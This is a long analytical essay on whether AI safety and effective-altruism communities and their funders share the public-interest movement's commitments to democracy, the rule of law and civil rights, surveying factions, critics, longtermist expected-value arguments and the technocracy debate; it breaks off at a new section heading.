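# Do AI safety communities and their funders share the public-interest movement's commitments to democracy and rights?

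## The two movements, their funders and the claim

Two loose groupings try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments regulate and use it. The public-interest movement consists of civil-rights, civil-liberties, consumer, labour and digital-rights groups and their funders, who seek to hold public and private power to account. The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and donors who worry mainly about catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Many of its early funders and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good.

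The two movements often support the same laws, yet many of their members distrust each other. Some of the distrust comes from disagreement about tactics and how likely a catastrophe is, and some concerns values. People in the public-interest movement, and critics elsewhere, say that parts of the AI safety and EA world do not hold democracy, the rule of law and civil rights as core commitments. Their criticisms range from accusations of contempt for elections to complaints that a foundation's grant database lists little funding for these causes.

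### The public-interest movement

The groups in this movement came to AI through work they were already doing. American civil-rights lawyers had long used statutes against discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, and they applied the same statutes when employers, banks and landlords began to leave such decisions to software. Consumer advocates could draw on the law against unfair and deceptive trade practices, and digital-rights groups on years of litigation over surveillance and free expression online. Public-interest technology is a newer strand, in which engineers and data scientists work for governments and charities, much as public-interest lawyers work for clients who cannot pay. Scholars of "AI ethics" supplied much of the research. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff trace that field to the older ethics of engineering and computing, and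 list autonomous weapons, lost jobs and algorithmic bias among the concerns that drove it up to about 2020.

In the United States, the American Civil Liberties Union litigates over surveillance and discrimination, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights coordinates lobbying by many civil-rights organisations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) defend privacy and free expression online. The AI Now Institute concentrates on corporate power. Its *Artificial Power* argues that nobody can hold the AI industry accountable to the public without confronting the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. AlgorithmWatch, which works from Berlin and Zurich, says it aims for a world where AI strengthens justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability. Coalitions do much of the lobbying. Bracy's *The Critics are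 Right* describes the coalition that her organisation, TechEquity, leads in California as more than 40 left-leaning groups from labour, civil rights, economic justice, consumer protection and privacy.

The movement's main donors include the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, the Omidyar Network and the Mozilla Foundation. Even donors who give in the name of democracy find that the word needs explaining. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026), published by the Packard Foundation, discusses what "democracy" now means in part of its opening chapter.

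### The AI safety community

The safety community began as a small subculture. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* starts its history around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list of transhumanists, people who welcome using technology to overcome humanity's biological limits. Those who wrote there included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, later an Oxford philosopher, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff, he and his colleagues at first wanted to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. In 2005 they turned to the danger that AGI might wipe people out, which also became a central subject at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.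 A community of "rationalists" grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and the blog LessWrong. They train themselves to reason better and prefer calculation to intuition in ethics as well as in science.

EA supplied most of the money and many of the staff. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) repeats the usual account of EA's origins, which begins with the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founding Giving What We Can in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary argues that EA came out of earlier conversations about AGI, though she concedes that it was not at first about AI. She points out that Yudkowsky had posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, and that Ord was working with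 Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

If EA began as a charity movement that weighed many causes and then adopted AI risk, its members could drop that cause and keep the movement. On Crary's account, the assumptions of the AGI milieu were part of EA from the start. Her dates show that people in the two circles knew each other early on, but they are weaker evidence that one circle influenced the other. Many in EA later took up longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions today.

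Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most important donor. Campos and Schiff describe it as the field's main grantmaker from soon after 2016, and think its influence is hard to overstate because so many training programmes, fellowships and new institutes depended on it. Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor in its early years, and Elon Musk gave the first large gift to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023. The company Anthropic is also relevant, as an employer and recently as a political donor. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Time magazine found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither of the siblings who run it, Dario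 and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, worry about an AI catastrophe spread well beyond the people who first raised it. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. By September 2026, 63% of Americans thought that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll that Nolan and Forlini cite. Someone who fears that outcome today may never have heard of longtermism, so a criticism that is true of an Oxford philosopher or a California foundation may not be true of the wider safety community.

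### Six factions and their vocabulary

Journalists and participants have often described a contest between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe the caricatures of both camps in detail to challenge them. They find that people in both camps want binding regulation, doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, and back many of the same proposals. They also find that the camps differ over how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and in their moral outlook. Work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) tends to express utilitarian values, meaning concern for the greatest total welfare, while work on AI ethics gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. But they list whether the concentration of power in AI companies is antidemocratic among the questions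 on which opinion doesn't divide neatly into two camps.

A finer classification comes from Kate Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a field guide to AI politics in the United States. She counts six groupings:

- The Tech Right, with money from venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, expects abundance from AI and wants one federal law to displace the AI laws of the states.
- AI Safety wants binding rules for the companies at the frontier. Its election money comes largely from Anthropic and people who work there.
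- AI Ethics is concerned with bias and discrimination. It has influence but spends nothing on elections.
- AI Populists ask who has power over AI, where the other factions start from what AI is. Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors pay for their campaigns.
- MAGA Populists are Trump voters and Republican candidates who distrust Big Tech and, increasingly, data centres.
- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

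The public-interest movement falls mostly under AI Ethics and AI Populists. Gage describes the populists as the accountability wing of the progressive movement entering AI politics. The categories overlap, however. Guardrails Alliance, a political committee that she files under AI Populists, takes money from two unions of teachers and professors, but its largest donor as of September was an OpenAI employee. *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, a post on effective altruism's main discussion site, the EA Forum, calls critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru natural allies. It urges as much support for her as possible, while complaining of the scorn she had shown for EA.

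Both movements are also divided internally. Within AI Safety, Gage separates Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, who want all development of advanced AI shut down, from Coefficient Giving and Anthropic. On children's safety, Fairplay wants companies to verify users' ages, but EFF and CDT regard that as an identity checkpoint on the internet. CDT signed a letter against age verification alongside Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. Building unions want the construction jobs from data centres that others want to stop. All of them could sincerely describe themselves as defenders of the public interest.

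Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, writes as a political practitioner. Judging by the institute's *AI Resource Guide* (2026), its readers are campaign managers, organisers, foundation officers and volunteers in progressive politics. She sorts people by their allies, their money and their positions in current political disputes, which is what such readers need. Her guide is therefore useful for understanding the politics of an American election year, but it is poor evidence of what people privately believe, and some of them would surely reject her labels.

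Her most useful page for judging the claim about values is a short list of words that mean different things to different factions.

| Word | Meaning | Who uses it so |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" | Preventing extinction | AI Safety |
| | Preventing bias and discrimination | AI Ethics |
| | Protecting children | MAGA Populists |
| | A disguise for regulation that favours incumbents | Tech Right |
| "Democratize AI" | Open-source models and deregulation | The venture-capital firm a16z |
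| | Public ownership and access | Mozilla, AI Populists |
| "Accountability" | Technical evaluations of models | AI Safety |
| | Antitrust cases and subpoenas | AI Populists |

The first of these shifts was already clear when Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" with "election integrity", a phrase that everyone endorses but each speaker defines differently. "Democratize" is especially misleading. When Microsoft's executives promised to democratize AI, they meant that more people would be able to use it, as the Carnegie Council (2024) article on the term points out. The article argues that spreading models is different from democracy, and that the value of spreading them depends on how well it serves the people affected. Neither widening access nor serving those people well requires a vote. "Accountability" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an evaluator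 measures what a model does, with no power to make its developer act on the result, or it can mean a power to compel, such as a subpoena. Counting how often these words appear on a foundation's website will therefore tell a researcher little about its values.

### Democracy, the rule of law and civil rights

Democracy means government by political equals through elections, participation and accountable institutions. The rule of law means that public, general laws bind those with power and that independent courts apply those laws. Civil rights are legally protected claims to equal treatment and basic liberties, which a majority or an official may not simply override.

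Democracy, civil rights and the rule of law support one another in ordinary politics, but they can also conflict, and critics tend to treat them as one thing. Voters in a city might approve police use of face recognition on every street. A court that struck the measure down because it burdens one minority would be protecting a civil right against a majority. A licensing agency staffed by engineers, with clear statutory powers and a right of appeal, can satisfy the rule of law while giving the public very little say. Proposals for governing AI often resemble this agency. Someone who favours one may be firmly committed to the rule of law but indifferent to public participation, and calling that person "undemocratic" would leave out the commitment to law.

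### Core and instrumental commitment

A person or organization has a core commitment to a value if they hold it for its own sake or treat it as a limit on their actions, and keep to it even when that means giving up other things they want. Their commitment is instrumental if they support the value because it brings about something else, and only for as long as it does.

If an environmental charity that restores rivers never mentions voting rights on its website, nobody concludes that its staff oppose elections. The charity might also campaign for public hearings on new dams because hearings usually stop them. If it turns against hearings once they start to approve dams, its commitment to them was instrumental. But if a friendly governor offers to cancel a county referendum on a dam because the charity expects to lose, and the charity declines the offer and loses, it has shown a core commitment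 to democracy, even if it has never published anything about democracy.

Tests for such a commitment vary in strength. The best is to look at what an organisation does when the commitment conflicts with its other interests, as with the referendum, but real conflicts are rare and outsiders seldom hear about the offers an organisation turned down. Stated reasons are easier to find. A writer may present elections as a limit on what anyone may do about AI, or as one factor that makes a good future more likely. These statements deserve a charitable reading, because people who address ministers and donors often give whatever reasons will persuade them, and a person can value democracy both in itself and for its results. An organisation's internal governance is also evidence, including who chooses its leaders, whether members can see where the money goes, and what happens to those who dissent. Budgets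 and publications show an organisation's priorities, but these are only a loose guide to its values.

An instrumental democrat and a core democrat behave alike until someone believes that a democratic decision will lead to disaster. Critics raise this concern about people who think extinction is possible within years, because a larger disaster makes a stronger case for an exception. The reply is that many democratic constitutions also allow emergency powers, and many people who believe in rights accept some exceptions when many lives are at stake. The dispute then becomes about who may declare the emergency, under what law, and who can end it.

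All these tests apply to the public-interest movement too. A group that demands local votes on data centres but would ignore the result if residents voted to build also has an instrumental commitment to democracy.

### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that some actors in the AI safety and EA world reject these values. Proving it would require an essay, proposal or leaked message in which a named person or organization argues for setting aside elections, courts or rights, or an act that sets them aside. A few clear cases would be enough, because the claim is only about "some" actors, but they would reveal little about everyone else. A moral doctrine that appears to permit such things is weaker evidence, because people hold doctrines for decades without drawing the conclusions that critics draw from them.

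The middle version of the claim is that many people in these communities value democracy and rights only as means to other ends. Philosophical papers can show that this reasoning exists, but showing that many people hold it would take surveys or interviews with a reasonable sample. The questions would also have to make respondents choose between these values and something they badly want, because almost everyone approves of democracy when they have to give up nothing for it.

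The weakest version of the claim is that many of these institutions do not put democracy, law and rights among their priorities. Mission statements, grant records and publication counts can settle that fairly well. This version is also the least damning, since a river charity is open to the same complaint. The omission matters more the closer an institution's work is to these subjects. A laboratory that studies the inner workings of neural networks has no more reason to discuss elections than the river charity has. A foundation that pays people to write AI laws, or to design institutions that would control AI, has strong reason to, and if its grantees never ask who consented to those institutions, the omission deserves an explanation.

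### Who has made it, and when

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021), published in December 2021, was an early criticism from inside the field of existential risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Cremer and Kemp worked at the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that specialised in the subject, and Cremer's companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, described them as early-career researchers within the community. In the summary to a later reprint, they wrote that the field's dominant approach rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most human beings do not share, and is "languorously undemocratic" because it fits the interests of elites who add to the danger. Their charge falls between the middle and the weakest versions of the claim, since they criticised a method and the narrow group whose values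 it encoded but did not accuse colleagues of wanting to abolish elections.

Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until her disputed departure in 2020, brought the criticism to a wide audience in November 2022 with a Wired article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". She argued that EA and its very rich donors were steering research towards the powerful systems they claimed to fear, and away from people whom existing systems already harmed. Her complaint was mainly about priorities and unaccountable money.

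Gebru later went much further with the philosopher Émile Torres, coining the acronym TESCREAL for a family of ideologies that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she explained that her own interest was the link between the AGI movement and eugenics. If that link holds for people working today, it supports the strongest version of the claim, because eugenics denies that people have equal standing. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres treats everyone who believes one of these ideas as believing the rest, although an effective altruist may well worry about AI and reject transhumanism. This is a sound objection to judging people by the origins of their ideas, since we cannot tell from a 1995 Extropian mailing list what a grant officer thinks thirty years later.

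AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, published in September 2025, states the middle version most clearly. It argues that longtermists' cost-benefit reasoning leaves no room for treating human rights as limits, and so criticizes a way of thinking more than anyone's motives.

In 2026 the charge came from several directions. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, asked why society was staking its economy and the future of democracy on cult-like beliefs about AGI. From the left, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, accused Silicon Valley's elite of embracing EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. On the right, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic in February of seeking a veto over the armed forces. His statement, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain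 risk*, said that decisions about the armed forces belonged to the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". In September Shyam Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, likened effective altruists to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Hegseth appealed to the authority of an elected president, whereas a civil-liberties lawyer who calls the same company undemocratic is likely to want courts and statutes that bind the president as well.

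Two further critics share the safety community's fear of catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warned in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that a large fraction of the people developing AI lean towards a utilitarianism far from most people's moral views. He warned that they might risk human extinction for the sake of blissful machines. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that EA is too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and he wants "humanists" to lead instead.

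## What the moral doctrines imply for democracy and rights

Philosophy can test AlgorithmWatch's charge that longtermist reasoning leaves no room for rights. Michele Loi wrote the position paper with Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp. They accept that future people matter and that we should try to leave them a decent world, but they object to the arithmetic that many longtermists attach to this belief. Their argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

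1. People who will live in the far future matter as much as people alive today.
2. To value an action, multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the action's expected value.
3. The future may hold so many people that even a small change in the risk of extinction has more expected value than any benefit confined to the present.
4. What we ought to do depends only on expected value. A violation of someone's rights is one cost among others, and a larger benefit can outweigh it.
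5. Therefore a large enough expected gain for the future outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive now.

Only the fourth premise removes the special status of rights. Someone can accept the first three and still hold, as Robert Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that rights are side-constraints, or limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, however good. AlgorithmWatch cites Nozick for this understanding of rights. Its argument therefore succeeds only against longtermists who hold the fourth premise.

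It also challenges the numbers behind the third. Estimates of when AI will match human abilities come from polling experts about something that has never happened, so unlike the odds of a coin toss, they aren't based on a record of past outcomes. If these estimates are only guesses, there is much less reason to let the far future dominate our decisions, even for someone who cares nothing about rights.

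### The case for strong longtermism

AlgorithmWatch traces this reasoning to *The case for strong longtermism*, a working paper in which the Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that what we do now matters chiefly for its effects on the far future. They begin with malaria nets, which save about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They then estimate the expected number of future people. Their main estimate is 10²⁴. Their most restricted one, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no computer is ever conscious.

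In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that even with 10¹⁴ future people, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. Each $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives, 4,000 times what $100 spent on malaria nets achieves. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind, and they list the figures among the weakest points in their case.

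To move from which outcomes are best to what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They argue that a person ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraints apply, and the personal freedoms they would give up are comparatively minor. They think decisions about charitable giving and careers meet these conditions; a donor who pays for asteroid detection instead of malaria nets, for example, violates nobody's rights.

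In a footnote, they ask whether their view would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They answer that it would not, because constraints as serious as the one against killing are plausibly absolute or nearly so, and a better expected outcome is not enough to override them. They add that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good without the atrocity. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

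So strong longtermism, as Greaves and MacAskill state it, does not include the premise that AlgorithmWatch needs. The position paper's notes do contain an objection to their argument about duty, which is that it treats people as bearers of value, whereas believers in duties and rights treat them as ends in themselves. That may be a good objection to their account of ethics, but it doesn't show that Greaves and MacAskill would let a large benefit outweigh a serious right.

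However, the protection they offer is incomplete. High stakes can still override comparatively minor constraints, and the doctrines leave unclear which constraints are serious, apart from a few examples such as torture. Many democratic rights look minor beside a right against torture. For example, nobody dies when an official cancels a public consultation or postpones a local election by a month.

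The protection is weaker still when the argument is applied to governments instead of donors. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, set out a version adapted to the choice of institutions. It omits the condition about serious side-constraints and holds that very high stakes largely outweigh every consideration except good results. They call the argument "simple and powerful", note that many people find it hard to accept, and spend much of their chapter asking how justice, freedom, legitimacy and democracy fare against it.

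Other philosophers deny that high stakes settle what we ought to do. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* asks whether the far future might matter most to the value of our options without determining our duties, and finds strong grounds for rejecting the principle that high stakes make constraints insignificant. Heikkinen's *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022) argues that strong longtermism conflicts with a range of theories that limit how far small benefits to many people can outweigh a large loss to one. Greaves and MacAskill think such theories would also rule out some duties that people plainly have. A Briton who went to fight in the Second World War gave each other person only a tiny expected benefit, and so does a citizen who votes, yet they think people plainly have a duty to act in some cases like these. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford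 issued both criticisms as well as Greaves and MacAskill's paper, so longtermists were debating this weakness in the doctrine among themselves before AlgorithmWatch wrote about it.

The doctrine may also apply to fewer decisions than its name suggests. Greaves and MacAskill consider it possible, but far from obvious, that far-future effects outweigh near-term ones in ordinary government policy. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. A doctrine that guides only part of a philanthropist's spending threatens a constitution much less than one that governs every act of state.

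### A million people's rights against a small cut in risk

Suppose a government could cut the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points by imprisoning a million people without trial. Suppose also that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, which is a hundredth of Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate. The imprisonments would then save 100 million lives in expectation (0.01% of a trillion).

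| Moral view | Reckoning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain expected value | 100 million lives gained, at most 1 million lost | Go ahead |
| Rights as side-constraints | Nobody may imprison a million innocent people to reduce a risk | Refuse |
| Expected value, counting damage to institutions | 100 million lives gained, 200 million lost through damaged institutions, and up to 1 million more | Refuse |

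On the plain view, imprisoning a million people leaves a net gain of 99 million lives, even if each imprisonment is as bad as a death. It would remain worthwhile until the cut in risk fell to one in a million. With 10²⁴ future people, the cut could fall to one in a billion billion. The more future people someone expects, the smaller the cut in risk needed to justify the imprisonment. "Saves" is also misleading, because in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the government imprisons a million people and makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

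A believer in absolute rights would reject the imprisonments however many lives they saved. Yet even Nozick, as Schmidt and Barrett point out, thought that preventing "catastrophic moral horrors" might override rights. Much depends on how someone defines the exception. A rule might permit a violation if it saves at least 1,000 expected lives for each person wronged. With a trillion future people, the imprisonments save 100 lives per prisoner and the rule forbids them, but with a hundred trillion they save 10,000 and the rule allows them. An exception that applies only when disaster is likely or already under way is much harder to exploit, because nobody can trigger it by assuming a larger future population.

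The instrumental view uses the same arithmetic but includes the damage mass detention would do to the courts, elections and press that a society needs to notice and deal with danger. If this damage raises the risk of extinction by 0.02 points, the action increases the risk by 0.01 points overall, and the expected result is a loss of 100 million lives in addition to the wrong done to the prisoners. AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity cannot then deal with existential threats. It suspects that longtermists neglect this chain because it is hard to model, but concedes that this suspicion needs empirical research.

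In this example the view favours respecting rights, but only because of the estimated damage to institutions, which nobody knows how to measure. If that damage were 0.005 points, the same view would favour imprisonment, with a net gain of 49 million lives. People who reason this way can defend rights more dependably by making refusal a fixed rule, on the grounds that officials who want to detain a million people will always underestimate the damage. But someone who adopts the rule for that reason still supports rights only as a means to an end, and may abandon them if an estimate ever seems trustworthy enough.

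### How effective altruists and longtermists reply

Many effective altruists say that their project excludes such actions. MacAskill's formal definition in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) places no limit on means, but in his commentary he writes that effective altruists are open to any means that violates no side-constraint, and that the community has a strong norm against "ends justify the means" reasoning. In their encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) put the limit in the definition itself, describing the project as trying to do the most good "without violating any side-constraints".

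This definition answers the accusation that effective altruism as such requires people to violate rights, but it gives much less assurance about effective altruists. If a donor stole money to buy malaria nets, the definition would let others say that he had not been practising effective altruism, but it would not have stopped him. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, Crary is willing to set aside whether an effective altruist must be a consequentialist, someone who judges actions by their results alone. She criticises the consequentialist positions that have shaped the movement's institutions in practice. Because her claim is about history and conduct, a definition cannot refute it.

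MacAskill's definition of effective altruism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and he rejects a looser definition because white supremacists could then qualify. But a benevolent expert could give everyone's interests equal weight without asking anyone's opinion, so this falls short of the political equality that supporters of democracy want. He also thinks effective altruists would be unlikely to work on correcting an injustice if they could do more good elsewhere. Activists and aid workers have this sort of position in mind when they complain, as Gabriel reports in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, that the movement overlooks equality, urgency and rights. A civil-rights lawyer who thinks society owes the victims of injustice redress will find such a choice cold, but a donor who sets priorities this way has not taken away anyone's rights.

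Another reply appeals to uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. Someone who is unsure whether to maximise expected value or respect rights can assign a probability to each theory and choose the action that scores best on average. MacAskill and Ord have defended a method of this kind. In the case of the million prisoners, suppose someone is 90% confident in plain expected value and 10% confident in a theory of rights. Under the first theory, the imprisonments gain 99 million lives. The theory of rights changes the decision only if, under it, each imprisonment is at least as bad as about 890 deaths. With a hundred trillion future people, the figure rises to about 90,000 deaths.

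Philosophers disagree about how to set such an exchange rate between theories. AlgorithmWatch rejects the method because it believes moral worth cannot be added up. The example supports this objection, because moral uncertainty gives rights more weight than plain expected value does, but a large enough future can still outweigh them if that weight is finite.

Longtermists can offer democracy firmer support because they fear permanent mistakes. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian state that builds superintelligent AI first. In their scenario, the state uses an AI police force to prevent rebellion and an AI army to rule out a coup, then hands control to an AI with the ruler's own goals. Such a regime could last as long as civilisation. Anyone who doubts that today's leaders have found the right values has good reason to keep elections, a free press and other means of correcting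 those values.

Schmidt and Barrett note that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, although some writers on climate have hoped for better from them. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals, and it found a strong positive correlation with democracy. The correlation may partly reflect wealth, since most rich countries are democracies. Still, Schmidt and Barrett conclude that longtermism is more likely to strengthen than weaken the instrumental case for democracy.

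They have more difficulty with legitimacy, a government's right to rule. The usual theories base this right on the consent of the governed, fair democratic procedures, or laws that all reasonable people could accept, and citizens may refuse longtermist policies on any of these grounds. The political theorist Ross Mittiga argues that emergencies, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, widen what a legitimate government may do. He adds that climate change may be a continuing emergency. Schmidt and Barrett reply that longtermists in particular should distrust a government that declares a permanent emergency, because it could turn into the lasting tyranny they fear.

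Gregory and Maheshwari argue in an EA Forum post that this attempt at reconciliation fails. They say institutions built for the far future would have to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, rely on experts, resist voters and put future people's interests first. One of their examples is a constitutional rule that nobody may alter AI safety protocols without a 90% majority. Citizens in 2075 who disagreed with the protocols could still be bound by decisions made in 2025.

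Gregory and Maheshwari claim that even moderate longtermism leads to all this, which seems too strong. A parliament could appoint a commissioner for future generations and still reject the commissioner's advice. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that improving institutions through experiment may work better than following a blueprint. But Gregory and Maheshwari have identified a real dilemma. A safeguard that a majority can repeal may be gone when people need it, while a mistake in one that no majority can repeal may last forever. Civil-rights advocates know this problem well, since a bill of rights is useful largely because a hostile majority cannot easily repeal it.

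### Whether results or equality justify democracy

Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether democracy is valuable in itself. Richard Arneson thinks only its results justify it. On his view, nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, so a society should use whichever political system produces the most just outcomes over time. He can count the protection of individual rights among those outcomes, so someone can value elections only for their results and still have a core commitment to civil rights.

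Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny both justify democracy by equality. Christiano starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. An equal vote lets them see that society is treating them as equals, which they could not see if one group imposed its judgment on everyone else. The same principle forbids a majority to strip a minority of its basic liberties. Kolodny is concerned with social hierarchy. He argues that people ruled by a wise few are their social inferiors, even if the few govern well, and that an equal opportunity to influence decisions prevents this.

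If a panel of engineers would make better decisions about AI safety than an elected legislature, with no harmful side effects, Arneson's theory favours putting the panel in charge. Christiano and Kolodny could accept a legislature that delegated technical decisions to the engineers and kept the power to overrule or dismiss them, but they would object if the panel ruled simply because it had more expertise. Whether elected representatives keep final authority over experts is often the central issue in proposals for controlling advanced AI.

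Instrumentalism about democracy is a respectable position that philosophers hold for reasons unconnected with effective altruism. A weaker form of it is also common. Schmidt and Barrett write that most theorists value democracy both for itself and for its results, and they cite John Halstead's argument that nearly all the major theories become instrumental when the moral stakes are very high. If Halstead is right, many critics of longtermism would also set democratic procedure aside to prevent a large enough disaster. In practice, the two sides differ in how often they believe they face one. A constitutional lawyer might expect a true emergency once in a career, while someone who thinks AI could cause extinction within years might see one in every major decision about the technology.

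Instrumentalists also have to ask whether experts really would decide better. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that when voters judge independently, the majority's reliability depends on whether each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If three voters each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right 35.2% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Schmidt and Barrett consider that questions about the far future may be so hard that ordinary voters fall below 50%, which would favour rule by experts. They also suggest that experts may be hardly better, in which case it would be wiser to draw on many people with different perspectives.

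### The charge of technocracy

Distrust of experts is central to *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, an early attack on these communities by the economist Glen Weyl (2019). Weyl defined technocracy as the view that experts with training in formal methods should make most policy, and he counted the rationalists, effective altruism and AI alignment among its more extreme examples. Technocrats, he wrote, choose targets and optimise for them out of public view, then invite the public to judge only the final outcome. He argued that every formal model leaves something out, and that its designers are most likely to overlook what people of their own class never experience. If outsiders have no say until the results are in, nobody corrects the design until a disaster has happened.

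Weyl supported this with two historical examples. Soviet planners blamed early warnings of famine in Ukraine on nationalist enemies and punished the people who gave them, until the evidence was overwhelming and it was too late. Brasília's designers produced a city that looked impressive from the air but worked badly on the ground. People who fear extinction should be the most troubled by his point that planners can recognize their errors too late, because nobody would survive an extinction to revise the model.

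Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular among rationalists, replied in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that Weyl had chosen only technocracy's failures. He countered that experts also imposed compulsory vaccination despite mass rallies against it, and that nine unelected judges desegregated American schools despite violent local resistance. He also argued that Weyl's examples did not fit Weyl's own definition of technocracy, since Robert Moses, who rebuilt much of New York, had no training in planning, and the architect of Brasília tested nothing before he built it.

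Alexander thought the term "technocracy" conflated several questions, including whether experts or the public decide, whether the people affected get a hearing, and whether decisions follow fixed rules or someone's judgment. He defended fixed rules as a protection against prejudice. He wrote that American universities gave up admission by examination in the 1920s because it let in more Jews than they wanted, and turned to a "holistic" judgment of character that made it easy to exclude them. Elections also follow a fixed rule, since the candidate with more votes wins regardless of whose supporters are wiser.

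Desegregation is his best example, because it shows democracy and civil rights in conflict. Public-interest lawyers rightly celebrate a ruling that many local majorities hated. But the judges applied a constitution, published their reasons, and heard a case brought by families whom segregation harmed. A group of experts that set AI policy from unpublished estimates would do none of these things. The example shows that experts should not always yield to popular opinion, but it does not refute Weyl's demand that they explain themselves in terms outsiders can challenge.

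Weyl conceded part of the argument. In a response that Alexander published as *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl admitted that he had done only limited research on the rationalists' views, though he thought some of Alexander's reply confirmed his concerns. By October 2021 he regretted having singled them out, and in *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism* (Weyl 2021) he wrote that guilt and shame about his own earlier habits of thought had driven his attacks. He added that he had sometimes conflated rationalists with effective altruists and longtermists. His 2019 essay is therefore weak evidence of what rationalists believe. However, his argument about closed groups of experts does not depend on his description of rationalists, and it applies equally to a central bank or a committee of civil-rights lawyers.

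### From doctrine to conduct

A moral doctrine shows what its adherents could justify. If the future is large enough, plain expected value permits imprisoning a million people to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. Anyone who holds that doctrine without qualification values rights at most as a means to good outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill's version does not permit such imprisonment, but it does not protect lesser democratic procedures.

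Predicting people's behaviour from their doctrine is much harder, even when they agree on every moral premise. Two officials who both maximise expected value would make opposite decisions about the prisoners if one estimated the damage to institutions at 0.005 points and the other at 0.02. A third might calculate that the prisoners should be imprisoned and still refuse, out of decency or fear of the courts. Officials who swore to uphold a constitution have also imprisoned thousands of innocent people.

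## What AI safety writers say about who should decide

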